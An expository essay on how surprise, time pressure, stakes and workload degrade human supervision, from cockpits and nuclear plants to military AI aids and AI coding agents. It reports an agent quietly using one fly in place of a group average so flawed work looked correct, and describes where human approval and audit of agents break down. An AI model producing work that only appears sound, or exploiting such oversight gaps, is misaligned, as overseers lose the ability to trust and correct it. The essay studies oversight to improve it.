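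*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, by Landman, Groen and colleagues, proposes a model in which startle and surprise impair pilots in different ways. Startle causes a burst of stress that can disturb both thinking and handling of the controls. A surprised pilot has to replace one understanding of the situation with another, which the researchers call reframing, before knowing what to do. Reframing takes deliberate thought, so it is hardest for a pilot who is also startled.

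Casner, Geven and Williams tested how surprise affects well-practised skills in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave them emergencies in the form they knew from training. All 18 responded correctly, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms, the pilots did not always recognise when to use their skills, and they often struggled or made critical errors.

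Unlike that study, *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) measured how surprised the pilots were. It tested 20 airline pilots who averaged about 7,000 flying hours. Each pilot practised recovering from stalls, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and then faced an identical stall twice, once after a warning and once without. Before the surprise stall, the researchers said that a new part of the experiment, about illusions of motion, had begun. They asked the pilot to look down at a scale and rate any sickness, and at that moment a strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

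Without a warning, the pilots' average response time roughly doubled, from 2.0 seconds to 4.1. With a warning, 16 of the 20 pilots began the recovery as the procedure requires, by pushing the nose down before making any large roll or rudder movement, but only 6 did so without one. Fourteen pilots met fewer of the four criteria when surprised, and none met more. Yet all 20 recovered safely both times, and they lost only about 190 feet more altitude on average when surprised.

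Some of the delay must come from glancing down from the instruments, but that doesn't so easily explain why pilots did the steps in the wrong order once they had begun to respond. Surprise seems to have disrupted a procedure they had practised minutes earlier. Stress doesn't explain the errors well, since heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both versions and reported anxiety did not differ significantly. The pilots had not practised the procedure to full proficiency, though, and Landman and colleagues accept that fuller training might have protected them.

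Surprised crews also misjudge real emergencies. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* describes a Boeing analysis of 69 take-offs that crews abandoned at high speed. The crews had misread the cause in 53.8 per cent of them. The cases came from an NTSB study of aircraft that ran off the end of the runway, so they probably exclude crews who diagnosed the problem correctly and stopped in time.

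### Working against the clock

Airport security is convenient for studying hurry because the task is the same whether or not there is a queue. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. The participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then moved a small window over it to search. Some had 10 seconds for each bag and others had 5.

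Participants checking images of bags for weapons were right 90.4 per cent of the time with 10 seconds per bag and 83.7 per cent with 5. Most of the difference came from missed weapons, as accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points for bags that contained one and by 4.0 points for bags that did not. Hurried participants moved the window faster but searched less of a harmless bag before clearing it. They also relied more on habit. In each half of the experiment, 70 per cent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, participants found weapons equally well wherever they were, but with 5 seconds they did 4.8 points better when the weapon was in the usual quarter. Some of the misses may have been late answers, because the experiment treated a failure to answer in time as a decision that the bag was safe.

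In half the trials, an automated aid marked each bag as safe or dangerous and was right 85 per cent of the time. The aid did not improve average accuracy, which was 86.3 per cent with it and 88.3 per cent without it, probably because the participants were already more accurate than the aid. Time pressure did not make them depend on it more. Rieger and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which people under extreme time pressure did follow a highly reliable aid more, and benefited from it. Following a machine in a hurry can be sensible if it is usually right and there is no time to check.

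The greater danger under time pressure is following wrong advice. On present evidence, hurry doesn't reliably make people do this more often, but it may make their errors worse when they do. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The advice improved performance overall, but in 7 per cent of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one after seeing bad advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent. It did seem to make the errors worse, because the experts relied more on the bad advice, though this second finding is tentative with only 28 participants.

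### What the crew of the *Vincennes* expected

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft. An operator picked up a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's recordings show that it was climbing steadily. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. The missiles killed all 290 people on Iran Air flight 655.

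The Navy's investigation suggested that stress and fixation on the task had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The reported descent may instead have come from another aircraft's data. The airliner's tracking number changed during the encounter, and its old number was reassigned to an American aircraft that was descending far away, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a descent. Expectation probably still mattered, because a crew that doubted it was facing an F-14 would have had more reason to check.

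### Experts who decide in seconds

Firefighters make good decisions under stress and time pressure, even though the evidence so far suggests that these conditions impair judgement. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed experienced fire commanders for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986) and examined 156 decisions. In about four-fifths of them, the commanders had not compared options. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, and they knew from this what to aim for, which signs to watch, what to expect and what to do. If they had time, they imagined carrying out the action, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

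If Klein is right, experts often lose nothing by considering fewer options, because the first option is usually good enough. But the evidence comes from commanders' memories of their own decisions, which people can remember as more orderly than they were. Chess provides a stricter test because an analyst can score every move. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared ordinary games with blitz games in 1988 and found that the quality of play fell much less in blitz among masters than among weaker players. Bruce Burns found in 2004 that results in blitz chess, where players have less than 5 per cent of the normal time, accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' skill.

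Chess players who are strong in slow games are also strong in fast ones, but they may still play worse when they hurry. Chabris and Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters made more errors, and larger ones, in rapid games than in slow ones. Expertise reduces the loss of control under time pressure but does not eliminate it.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long been sceptical of expert intuition, agreed on when to trust it. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Chess masters meet both conditions, and fire commanders mostly do. Someone who supervises a reliable automated system may never have seen its rare faults, even after seeing the common ones many times in training.

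An unfamiliar failure may look enough like a familiar problem to prompt the wrong response from an expert. If it resembles nothing the expert has seen, they have to reason it out using working memory and flexible thinking, both of which stress weakens. Stress may also make it harder to notice when a failure only looks familiar. *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* (2015) reports an experiment in which people with strong hormonal stress reactions judged images as accurately as others but were worse at telling which of their answers were right. The experiment grouped people by how strongly they reacted to an interpersonal challenge and did not compare a stressed group with an unstressed one, so personality differences could also explain the result.

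### Training for the unexpected

Varied practice can help experts recognise a wider range of failures. The research group that had earlier surprised pilots with a stall trained 20 airline pilots to handle engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Ten practised each failure repeatedly in the same form and knew what was coming. The other ten met the failures in mixed order, with different timing, wind and affected side, and at first had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong. This second group took longer to identify some of the faults during practice.

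In the test, an engine lost power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect, a combination neither group had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four of the pilots with predictable training lost control in flight.

The pilots also faced a faulty airspeed indicator, which was unrelated to the failures they had practised. The two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they found the fault or how well they felt they understood it. Varied practice seems to have taught the first group how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, rather than how to cope with surprises in general. An airline or plant that wants its crews to handle unfamiliar failures therefore has to vary the practice and choose well which principles it covers. The pilots practised for about 30 minutes and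 were tested soon afterwards, so the test doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

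## How high stakes change the willingness to intervene

High stakes affect a supervisor in three ways. They cause stress, which narrows attention and weakens working memory. They change what the supervisor stands to gain or lose by overriding a machine. They can also make the corrective action harmful or impossible to undo, as when an emergency shutdown cuts off a city's electricity. The last two can stop even a calm and skilled operator from acting, because they affect the decision to intervene rather than the ability to diagnose the problem.

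### The cost of each mistake

An operator who doubts a machine can make two mistakes: overriding it when it was right, or leaving it alone when it was wrong. Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong, N the cost of a needless override and M the extra loss from missing a necessary one. Overriding has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × N, which rearranges to

p > N / (N + M)

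The right-hand side is the threshold, which is how likely a fault must be before overriding makes sense. The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Whose costs | Needless override (N) | Missed override (M) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| The operator's, with equal blame for both mistakes | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| The operator's, with blame mainly for needless overrides | 10 | 2 | 83% |
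| The operator's, with blame mainly for missed faults | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |

If the chance of a fault is 20 per cent, the company would want an override, but an operator who faces equal blame for a needless override and a missed fault is better off leaving the machine alone. Blame can also push the threshold for intervening too low. An operator who fears only missed faults will shut the plant down at the slightest doubt, and needless shutdowns create their own hazards, as the one at Millstone did.

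If the loss from a needless intervention and the loss from a missed one both grow tenfold, the threshold for intervening stays the same. Higher stakes should therefore change the decision only if they raise one loss proportionally more than the other.

### Experiments on risk, accountability and reward

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes three experiments that fit this pattern fairly well. Students read about a computer and a set of gauges that disagreed, learned how reliable each was, and chose which to follow.

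In the first experiment, 70 students imagined flying a two-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed the other engine failing. Students followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the nearest airport made no difference. A distant airport makes it more dangerous to turn off the wrong engine, but this is true whichever source the student follows.

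In the other two experiments, one source warned of a problem and the other showed none. The 69 students who imagined driving a car tended to stop in a safe neighbourhood, even if the warning came from the less reliable source. In a dangerous neighbourhood, where stopping was riskier, they had no clear preference. The 61 students who imagined running a nuclear plant generally favoured shutting it down, especially if a missed fault could release radiation.

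Skitka calls this an "action bias" and treats it as a departure from rational choice, but acting on the less reliable source can be sensible. Suppose the source giving the warning is right 80 per cent of the time, the reassuring source is right 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and a fault was as likely as not beforehand. The chance of a fault is then about 31 per cent, which justifies a shutdown if a missed fault does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a needless shutdown. Faults are much rarer in a working plant, so the same warning would be a weaker reason to shut down. The students also had nothing to lose by being wrong.

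People might check a machine more carefully if they have to answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flying task. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on an automated aid. Wilkins, who cites the experiment in a thesis on accountability, notes that little research has examined accountability in work with automation.

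*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for every flight they make, so an experimenter's demand may add little. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

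Large rewards can make people worse at a task even when they want to do it well. For *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues paid people in the United States and rural India according to their performance, with rewards ranging from small to very large compared with their usual pay. Very high rewards generally worsened performance, but students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pressed keys faster for more money, even though they got worse at adding numbers. Diagnosing a fault is more like adding numbers than pressing keys. However, these participants were trying to win money, so the result may not apply to people trying to prevent a disaster.

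Studies of AI advice differ on whether higher stakes improve decisions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI, and a larger bonus made them less likely to accept its wrong answers. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Filiz, Judek and colleagues had people choose between a human expert and a more accurate algorithm. Participants rejected the algorithm more often for serious tasks, such as reading medical scans, than for trivial ones, such as choosing recipes. The maze-solvers could check each answer themselves, while people in the second study could only choose whom to trust, so higher stakes may help most when people can check the machine.

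### The delayed cooling step at Davis-Besse

On 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost all water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs the event from plant records and interviews.

At 1.35 a.m. one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later. Two valves then closed when they should not have, cutting off the steam that drove the other pump. As the water levels in the steam generators fell, an operator tried to start the emergency supply early but pressed the wrong pair of buttons, out of five identical pairs on a panel near the floor. Pressing that pair signalled a leak in both steam generators, so the control system cut them off from the emergency supply. The shift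 supervisor corrected the mistake in about a minute, but the emergency supply valves failed to reopen, and both emergency pumps had already shut down because they were running too fast.

By 1:44 the crew had run out of options in the control room, and operators ran through the plant to restart equipment by hand. The assistant shift supervisor got a separate startup pump ready in about 4 minutes, a job that had taken other operators 15 to 20 minutes in walk-throughs.

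The shift supervisor could also have used feed-and-bleed cooling, in which the crew pumps water directly into the reactor and lets hot water escape through a relief valve. This would have released radioactive water inside the containment building and closed the plant for days of cleaning. The emergency procedure required it once both steam generators had boiled dry and no feedwater was available. One of the operators suggested it twice. The operations superintendent said by telephone to prepare for it if no emergency pump was working within a minute. The supervisor waited for the operators to restore the pumps.

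Asked why, the supervisor called it "a pretty drastic step" and spoke of wanting to wait until the procedure required it. The procedure already required it by then, because plant records show that both steam generators met the definition of "dry" at 1:48:51, more than two and a half minutes before the startup pump began to deliver water. But the crew could not easily have known this. One test was whether the water was below 8 inches, which was hard to read on a gauge that ran from 0 to 250. The other was whether the pressure was below a limit and falling, but the control room had no recorder to show the trend, and both channels of the computer display that could have shown it were out of service.

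The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that operators have a "natural reluctance" to take steps with major economic consequences, and that procedures should state precisely when to take them. It is impossible to tell from the event how much of the delay came from reluctance and how much from poor instruments. The two probably reinforced each other, since a supervisor might take an inexpensive step based on a rough reading but want a clear reading before taking an expensive one. A precise instruction helps with both problems, because the supervisor knows what to look for and has some protection from blame.

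Caution also slowed the work on the pumps. One operator feared damaging a valve and turned its handwheel too gently to open it against the steam pressure. The investigators mainly blamed inexperience and estimated that operators who knew how to reset the pumps and open the valves would have restored emergency water about 5 minutes sooner.

Waiting was not necessarily a bad choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that feed-and-bleed costs 10 units and the crew has a 90 per cent chance of restoring feedwater within a few minutes. Acting now costs 10 units for certain. Waiting costs nothing if the water returns. If it doesn't, the crew still has to pay the 10 units, and the delay adds a risk r of damaging the core, which would cost 10,000. Waiting has the lower expected cost if

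0.1 × (10 + 10,000r) < 10

This holds as long as r is below 0.9 per cent.

At Davis-Besse, waiting a few minutes probably added little risk. The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had calculated that if nobody acted, the core would start to be exposed about 37 minutes after a complete loss of feedwater. The crew restored feedwater after nearly 12 minutes, and the event caused no major damage to the plant. A much longer wait would have been dangerous. In the same calculations, opening the relief valve and starting both makeup pumps after 30 minutes only delayed the core's exposure until more than an hour after the loss. Preventing exposure also required the startup pump.

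### Petrov and the missile warning

The same reluctance can prevent a disastrous action. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow reported a missile coming from the United States, and later four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was responsible for notifying his superiors of an attack. Soviet strategy called for immediate nuclear retaliation if the warning systems detected incoming missiles. Petrov judged the warnings to be false, and no missiles arrived. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches.

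Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the computers. An American first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles, the satellite system was new and not wholly trustworthy, and ground radar had picked up nothing. The lack of radar detections was weak evidence at first, because ground radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. Petrov based the first two reasons on information the computers did not have.

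At Davis-Besse, intervening was itself the drastic step, whereas Petrov intervened by refusing to pass on a warning that could have led to one. Dismissing a real warning or passing on a false one could have been catastrophic, but dismissing it left more room for correction. If the missiles had been real, radar might still have detected them a few minutes later, but nobody could have recalled a Soviet counter-attack.

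Petrov's case supports only limited conclusions. He turned out to be right to dismiss the warning, but an officer who dismissed a genuine warning for similar reasons would have made a terrible mistake. No one knows what the Soviet leaders would have done with the warning Petrov received, and accounts differ on whether he told his superiors about it at the time.

Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to record the incident properly. He received no reward and believed that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system. People who correctly override a system can still suffer for it if the override embarrasses others.

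### Authority without time

Militaries now use AI decision aids in work where people face similar choices. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that such an aid can leave a person with full authority to reject its advice but too little time to use that authority. They describe two ways this can happen.

After a nuclear missile launch, leaders typically have less than 30 minutes before the missile arrives. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster analysis of sensor data would give leaders longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would have to spend time checking the result. A system's average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular warning is correct, AI can make perceptual errors that a person would not, and its reasoning is often hard to inspect. If checking takes more time than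 the AI saves, leaders will have less time to decide than they would without it.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, are more hopeful about automation in general, arguing that proper use could improve reliability and give leaders more time in a crisis. But they mostly mean older systems that follow fixed rules, and they consider machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. They also warn that people might surrender their judgement to the system. Whether an aid saves time overall depends on how long people need to check it, and neither paper measures this.

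In the other case, commanders create the time pressure. Amoroso and colleagues rely on reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call about Israeli targeting in Gaza, which quote anonymous military sources. One source described an increase from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another said that people typically spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Sources also said that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, and that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examine targets independently.

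If the reports are accurate, the reviewers had an incentive to approve targets, because rejecting one took time and lowered their output, while approving one had little downside for them. Amoroso and colleagues add that people may be blamed if they override an AI and the override goes wrong, but can blame the AI if they follow its bad advice. Cummings also warns, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, that decision aids may weaken people's sense of moral responsibility.

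Amoroso and colleagues recommend designing systems to slow down the most serious decisions, assigning responsibility clearly at every level of command, and training people to be sceptical of the systems' advice. They would like a treaty to require these measures or, failing that, for national military manuals to do so.

### Exercising control earlier

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that if last-second overrides are least reliable when the stakes are highest, people should exercise most of their control when they design a system and set its rules. Santoro's example is a white van that might carry either explosives or civilians. Any rule for attacking it has to balance missed threats against harm to innocent people. Santoro thinks commanders and political leaders should settle that balance in advance, which amounts to choosing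 the threshold N / (N + M) for the operator. Operators would then monitor the whole system for signs of failure rather than approve each attack.

Santoro answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for fixed rules by arguing that a stressed person is also likely to fail in a situation too new for a well-trained model. This reply is weakest in cases like Petrov's, where the satellite system gave a wrong result with high confidence and the officer could use knowledge from outside it. The argument is stronger when the operator has no information beyond the system's. A person watching for a wider failure also has to notice it, understand it and act in time.

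Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that moving control to the design stage spreads authority among designers, commanders and operators, which makes it less clear who answers for the outcome. Santoro thinks military law can handle this, because it already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and the same distinctions could apply to engineers and procurement officers.

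### Blame for the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator instead of being shared, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

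An experiment on public opinion partly supports this. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a human and an automated car shared the driving and a pedestrian died. When only one had erred, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had erred, participants blamed the machine less. People therefore don't automatically blame the human, but a human error can draw attention away from a machine's.

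Elish's idea seems to describe a common risk rather than a rule, since real cases have gone both ways. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but brought no criminal charges against the company. But after the 737 MAX crashes, US prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud. The Davis-Besse investigators listed the operators' errors but also criticised the button panel, the instruments and the training, and praised the crew's work as a group. Who is blamed can depend heavily on how far investigators look beyond the last person to act.

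Elish's account also conflicts with the claim that operators can safely blame the AI after following bad advice. Operators have a reason to check the machine if they take the blame whenever something goes wrong, but if they take it only for failed overrides, they have a reason to approve whatever the machine recommends. The crash experiment suggests that the public would blame an operator who failed to correct a faulty machine, but an operator deciding whether to override it may care more about what a superior will say.

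## When one person supervises many fast systems

The pilots and operators described so far mostly looked after one aircraft or one plant. Someone who supervises several systems can lose control of one just by attending to another, even if they are calm, skilled and free to intervene. Robotics researchers have a formula for how many systems one person can handle, and it shows how sharply that number falls when the systems run into trouble.

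### The fan-out formula

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can manage at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it to gauge how much of a person's attention a robot demands. It depends on two times, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define as follows. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person can expect to spend bringing it back to its best performance. Then

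Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first one works alone, and the 1 stands for the first robot.

If a system runs for 10 minutes unattended and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can handle six. If trouble doubles the attention each system needs to 4 minutes, the formula gives 3.5, so the person can handle only three. If trouble also halves the time each system can run unattended to 5 minutes, the person can handle two. Higher standards also reduce the number, because a system that has to perform better needs attention sooner.

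The formula gives an upper limit. It assumes that the systems are identical and independent, and it leaves the operator no rest. Six systems that each need 2 minutes of attention in every 12 fill all 12 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite earlier studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. To stay within 70 per cent, the same person could handle four systems rather than six.

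### When systems have to wait

Cummings and Mitchell also added waiting time to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A system in trouble waits because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. In the first example, an average wait of 3 minutes cuts the fan-out from six to three.

Waits build up even when nothing unusual happens, because systems don't need help at regular intervals. Suppose one person supervises six systems with the same averages as before, but the times vary randomly, following exponential distributions. Standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 2.8 minutes for the operator. If interactions take 4 minutes on average instead of 2, the wait nearly quadruples, to 10.7 minutes.

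Simultaneous failures are worse, because the formula assumes that systems mostly need attention at different times. A lost network connection or a faulty software update can stop all six at once. If each takes 2 minutes to fix and can't be saved after 5, the operator can save two of them. If each takes 4 minutes, the operator can save only one. An operator with a single system would have saved it in either case. Each system still has 5 minutes, but that time now has to cover the wait while the operator fixes others as well as its own repair.

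### Experiments with several drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, on a simulated mission in which each supervised four drones attacking air defences. The participants used one of four planning aids:

- a table of times and targets;
- a timeline showing the same information;
- a timeline that also marked busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule;
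- a timeline combined with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto.

Everyone did two half-hour sessions. The easier one included 7 events that required a change of plan, and the harder one included 13.

Unnoticed problems caused most of the delay, 63 per cent in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds waiting in a queue and 82 seconds while the operator worked on a solution. Some operators forgot to arm and fire, leaving a drone circling, and others let one fly into a threat area.

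Adding these delays to the formula reduced the predicted fan-out in the harder session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the planning aid. The reduction was smallest with automatic firing. One aid recommended schedule changes to reduce people's workload, but its users kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each aid, so the differences between aids are uncertain. The experiment measured delays rather than error rates, so it doesn't show how often a delay ruined an attack.

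A larger experiment with 74 participants supports the general pattern. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings) found that vehicles waited longer when their operators were busier, and that a computer model of the task was more accurate when it included this link.

How many vehicles one person can safely supervise depends on the vehicles and the mission. In a review of such studies, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) report that operators managed up to 12 cruise missiles that flew and navigated themselves, while the estimate for combat drones on a more demanding mission was five. Researchers at Coventry University also estimated that one person could remotely supervise five self-driving vehicles, though the number would be lower if a vehicle often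 needed help. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, considers the older fan-out models of how many robots one person can control too optimistic, partly because their variables don't separate what the robot can do from how the person behaves.

### Alarm floods

An alarm should help an operator notice a problem sooner. But in a large plant, one fault can push dozens of pressures, temperatures and flows past their limits, and each may set off its own alarm. The operator then has to pick out the few alarms that matter from the many that follow from them. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, which would have given each of them about 5 seconds per alarm if they had split the alarms equally.

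Engineers usually define an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191 recommend an average of about one alarm every 10 minutes in normal operation. They advise plants to remove alarms that require no action, rank the rest by urgency and suppress those that only repeat another alarm. These limits are rules of thumb, and a plant with no alarms for most of the month can meet the average but still overwhelm its operators in the one hour when they need the alarms.

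Hospitals and computer-security teams have similar trouble on ordinary days. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites studies in which intensive-care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day and 85 to 99.4 per cent of clinical alarms were invalid. Security teams in an industry survey averaged 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds, and could not deal with two-thirds of them.

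### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent takes a goal in plain language, plans how to reach it and carries out the steps with software tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Agents act quickly and produce long records, and one person can start several at once. Their supervisors therefore face the same problem as the drone operators, made harder because failed work may look finished.

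Passi and Singh (2026) studied supervision in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. Their report for the research institute Data & Society, *The Oversight Fallacy*, describes three ways to supervise an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it as it runs, and steering it beforehand with instructions and limits.

Auditing can be slow. In a separate study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Reading those messages at a normal pace would take about half an hour. If a team of agents works unattended for 10 minutes and a full audit takes 30 minutes, the fan-out formula gives 1.3, so one person could not keep up with even two such teams.

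Checking only the answer is faster but misses faults in the method. The laboratory asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the fault only when they reviewed the steps.

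Monitoring leaves even less time to understand a fault. The laboratory's lead researcher checked another analysis by plotting the movements of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate. The plot was quick to read and could reveal a serious mix-up. But some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent moving data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible. The neglect time in the fan-out formula has then run out with no visible sign.

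With steering, a person does more work beforehand so that the agent can safely run for longer. In one small experiment, an agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with sparse ones. But people who have to spell out every step lose much of the benefit of delegating, and they can only rule out mistakes they foresee.

Passi and Singh's examples show how supervision can fail, but they come from one laboratory and can't show how often it does. They support their broader claim, that users often lack the practical means to supervise agents, with argument and observation rather than measurement. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further, arguing that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. It is a position paper, but it draws on research, including a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's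 plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct.

Better displays can help one person supervise several systems. *ParallelPilot*, a tool for developers who run several coding agents at once, keeps track of the agents' plans and shows which ones need attention. In a controlled study of 16 people (*ParallelPilot*, 2026), participants with the tool finished more tasks, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them, but some also felt less familiar with the code. A tool that lets a person run more agents may therefore leave them understanding less of each one's work.

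### What happens to approvals

Many coding agents ask the user's permission before running a command. Approvals leave a record, so researchers have measured them better than most other forms of supervision.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure proves little by itself. But the company also had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers had the authority to refuse, but they blocked the dangerous command only 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

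Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline.

Approval also rose among people reviewing agents' finished work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. The number of comments per review on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects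 fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

The explanation for these measurements is still open. Yu and colleagues favour habit under a growing workload, but acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. If the agents improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be a reasonable response. Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half. Yu and colleagues suspect that the code spent more time waiting in a queue and less time under inspection, but they can't separate the two in their data.

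Developers' accounts fit the habit explanation. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompts gave users too little information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. Even an attentive user can't tell whether to refuse it without opening the file.

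### Routing alerts by the operator's load

Most systems that choose which alerts to show a person use only information about the alert, such as its severity or the AI's uncertainty about it. Conklin and colleagues propose also considering how busy the person is. Their example is a submarine technician who helps track other vessels and plan the use of weapons while watching a security display for nearly a thousand networked devices.

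Their system would estimate the technician's workload from data that the submarine already collects. More than 15 nearby vessels, for instance, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as a high load, and the system would then hold back low-value alerts. It would separately estimate the risk of an intrusion and show more alerts when the submarine had an open communications link. Depending on the load and the risk, the system could:

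- handle an alert itself and keep a record;
- ask the technician to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning;
- ask for a full review;
- send the case to experts on shore, if the submarine could reach them.

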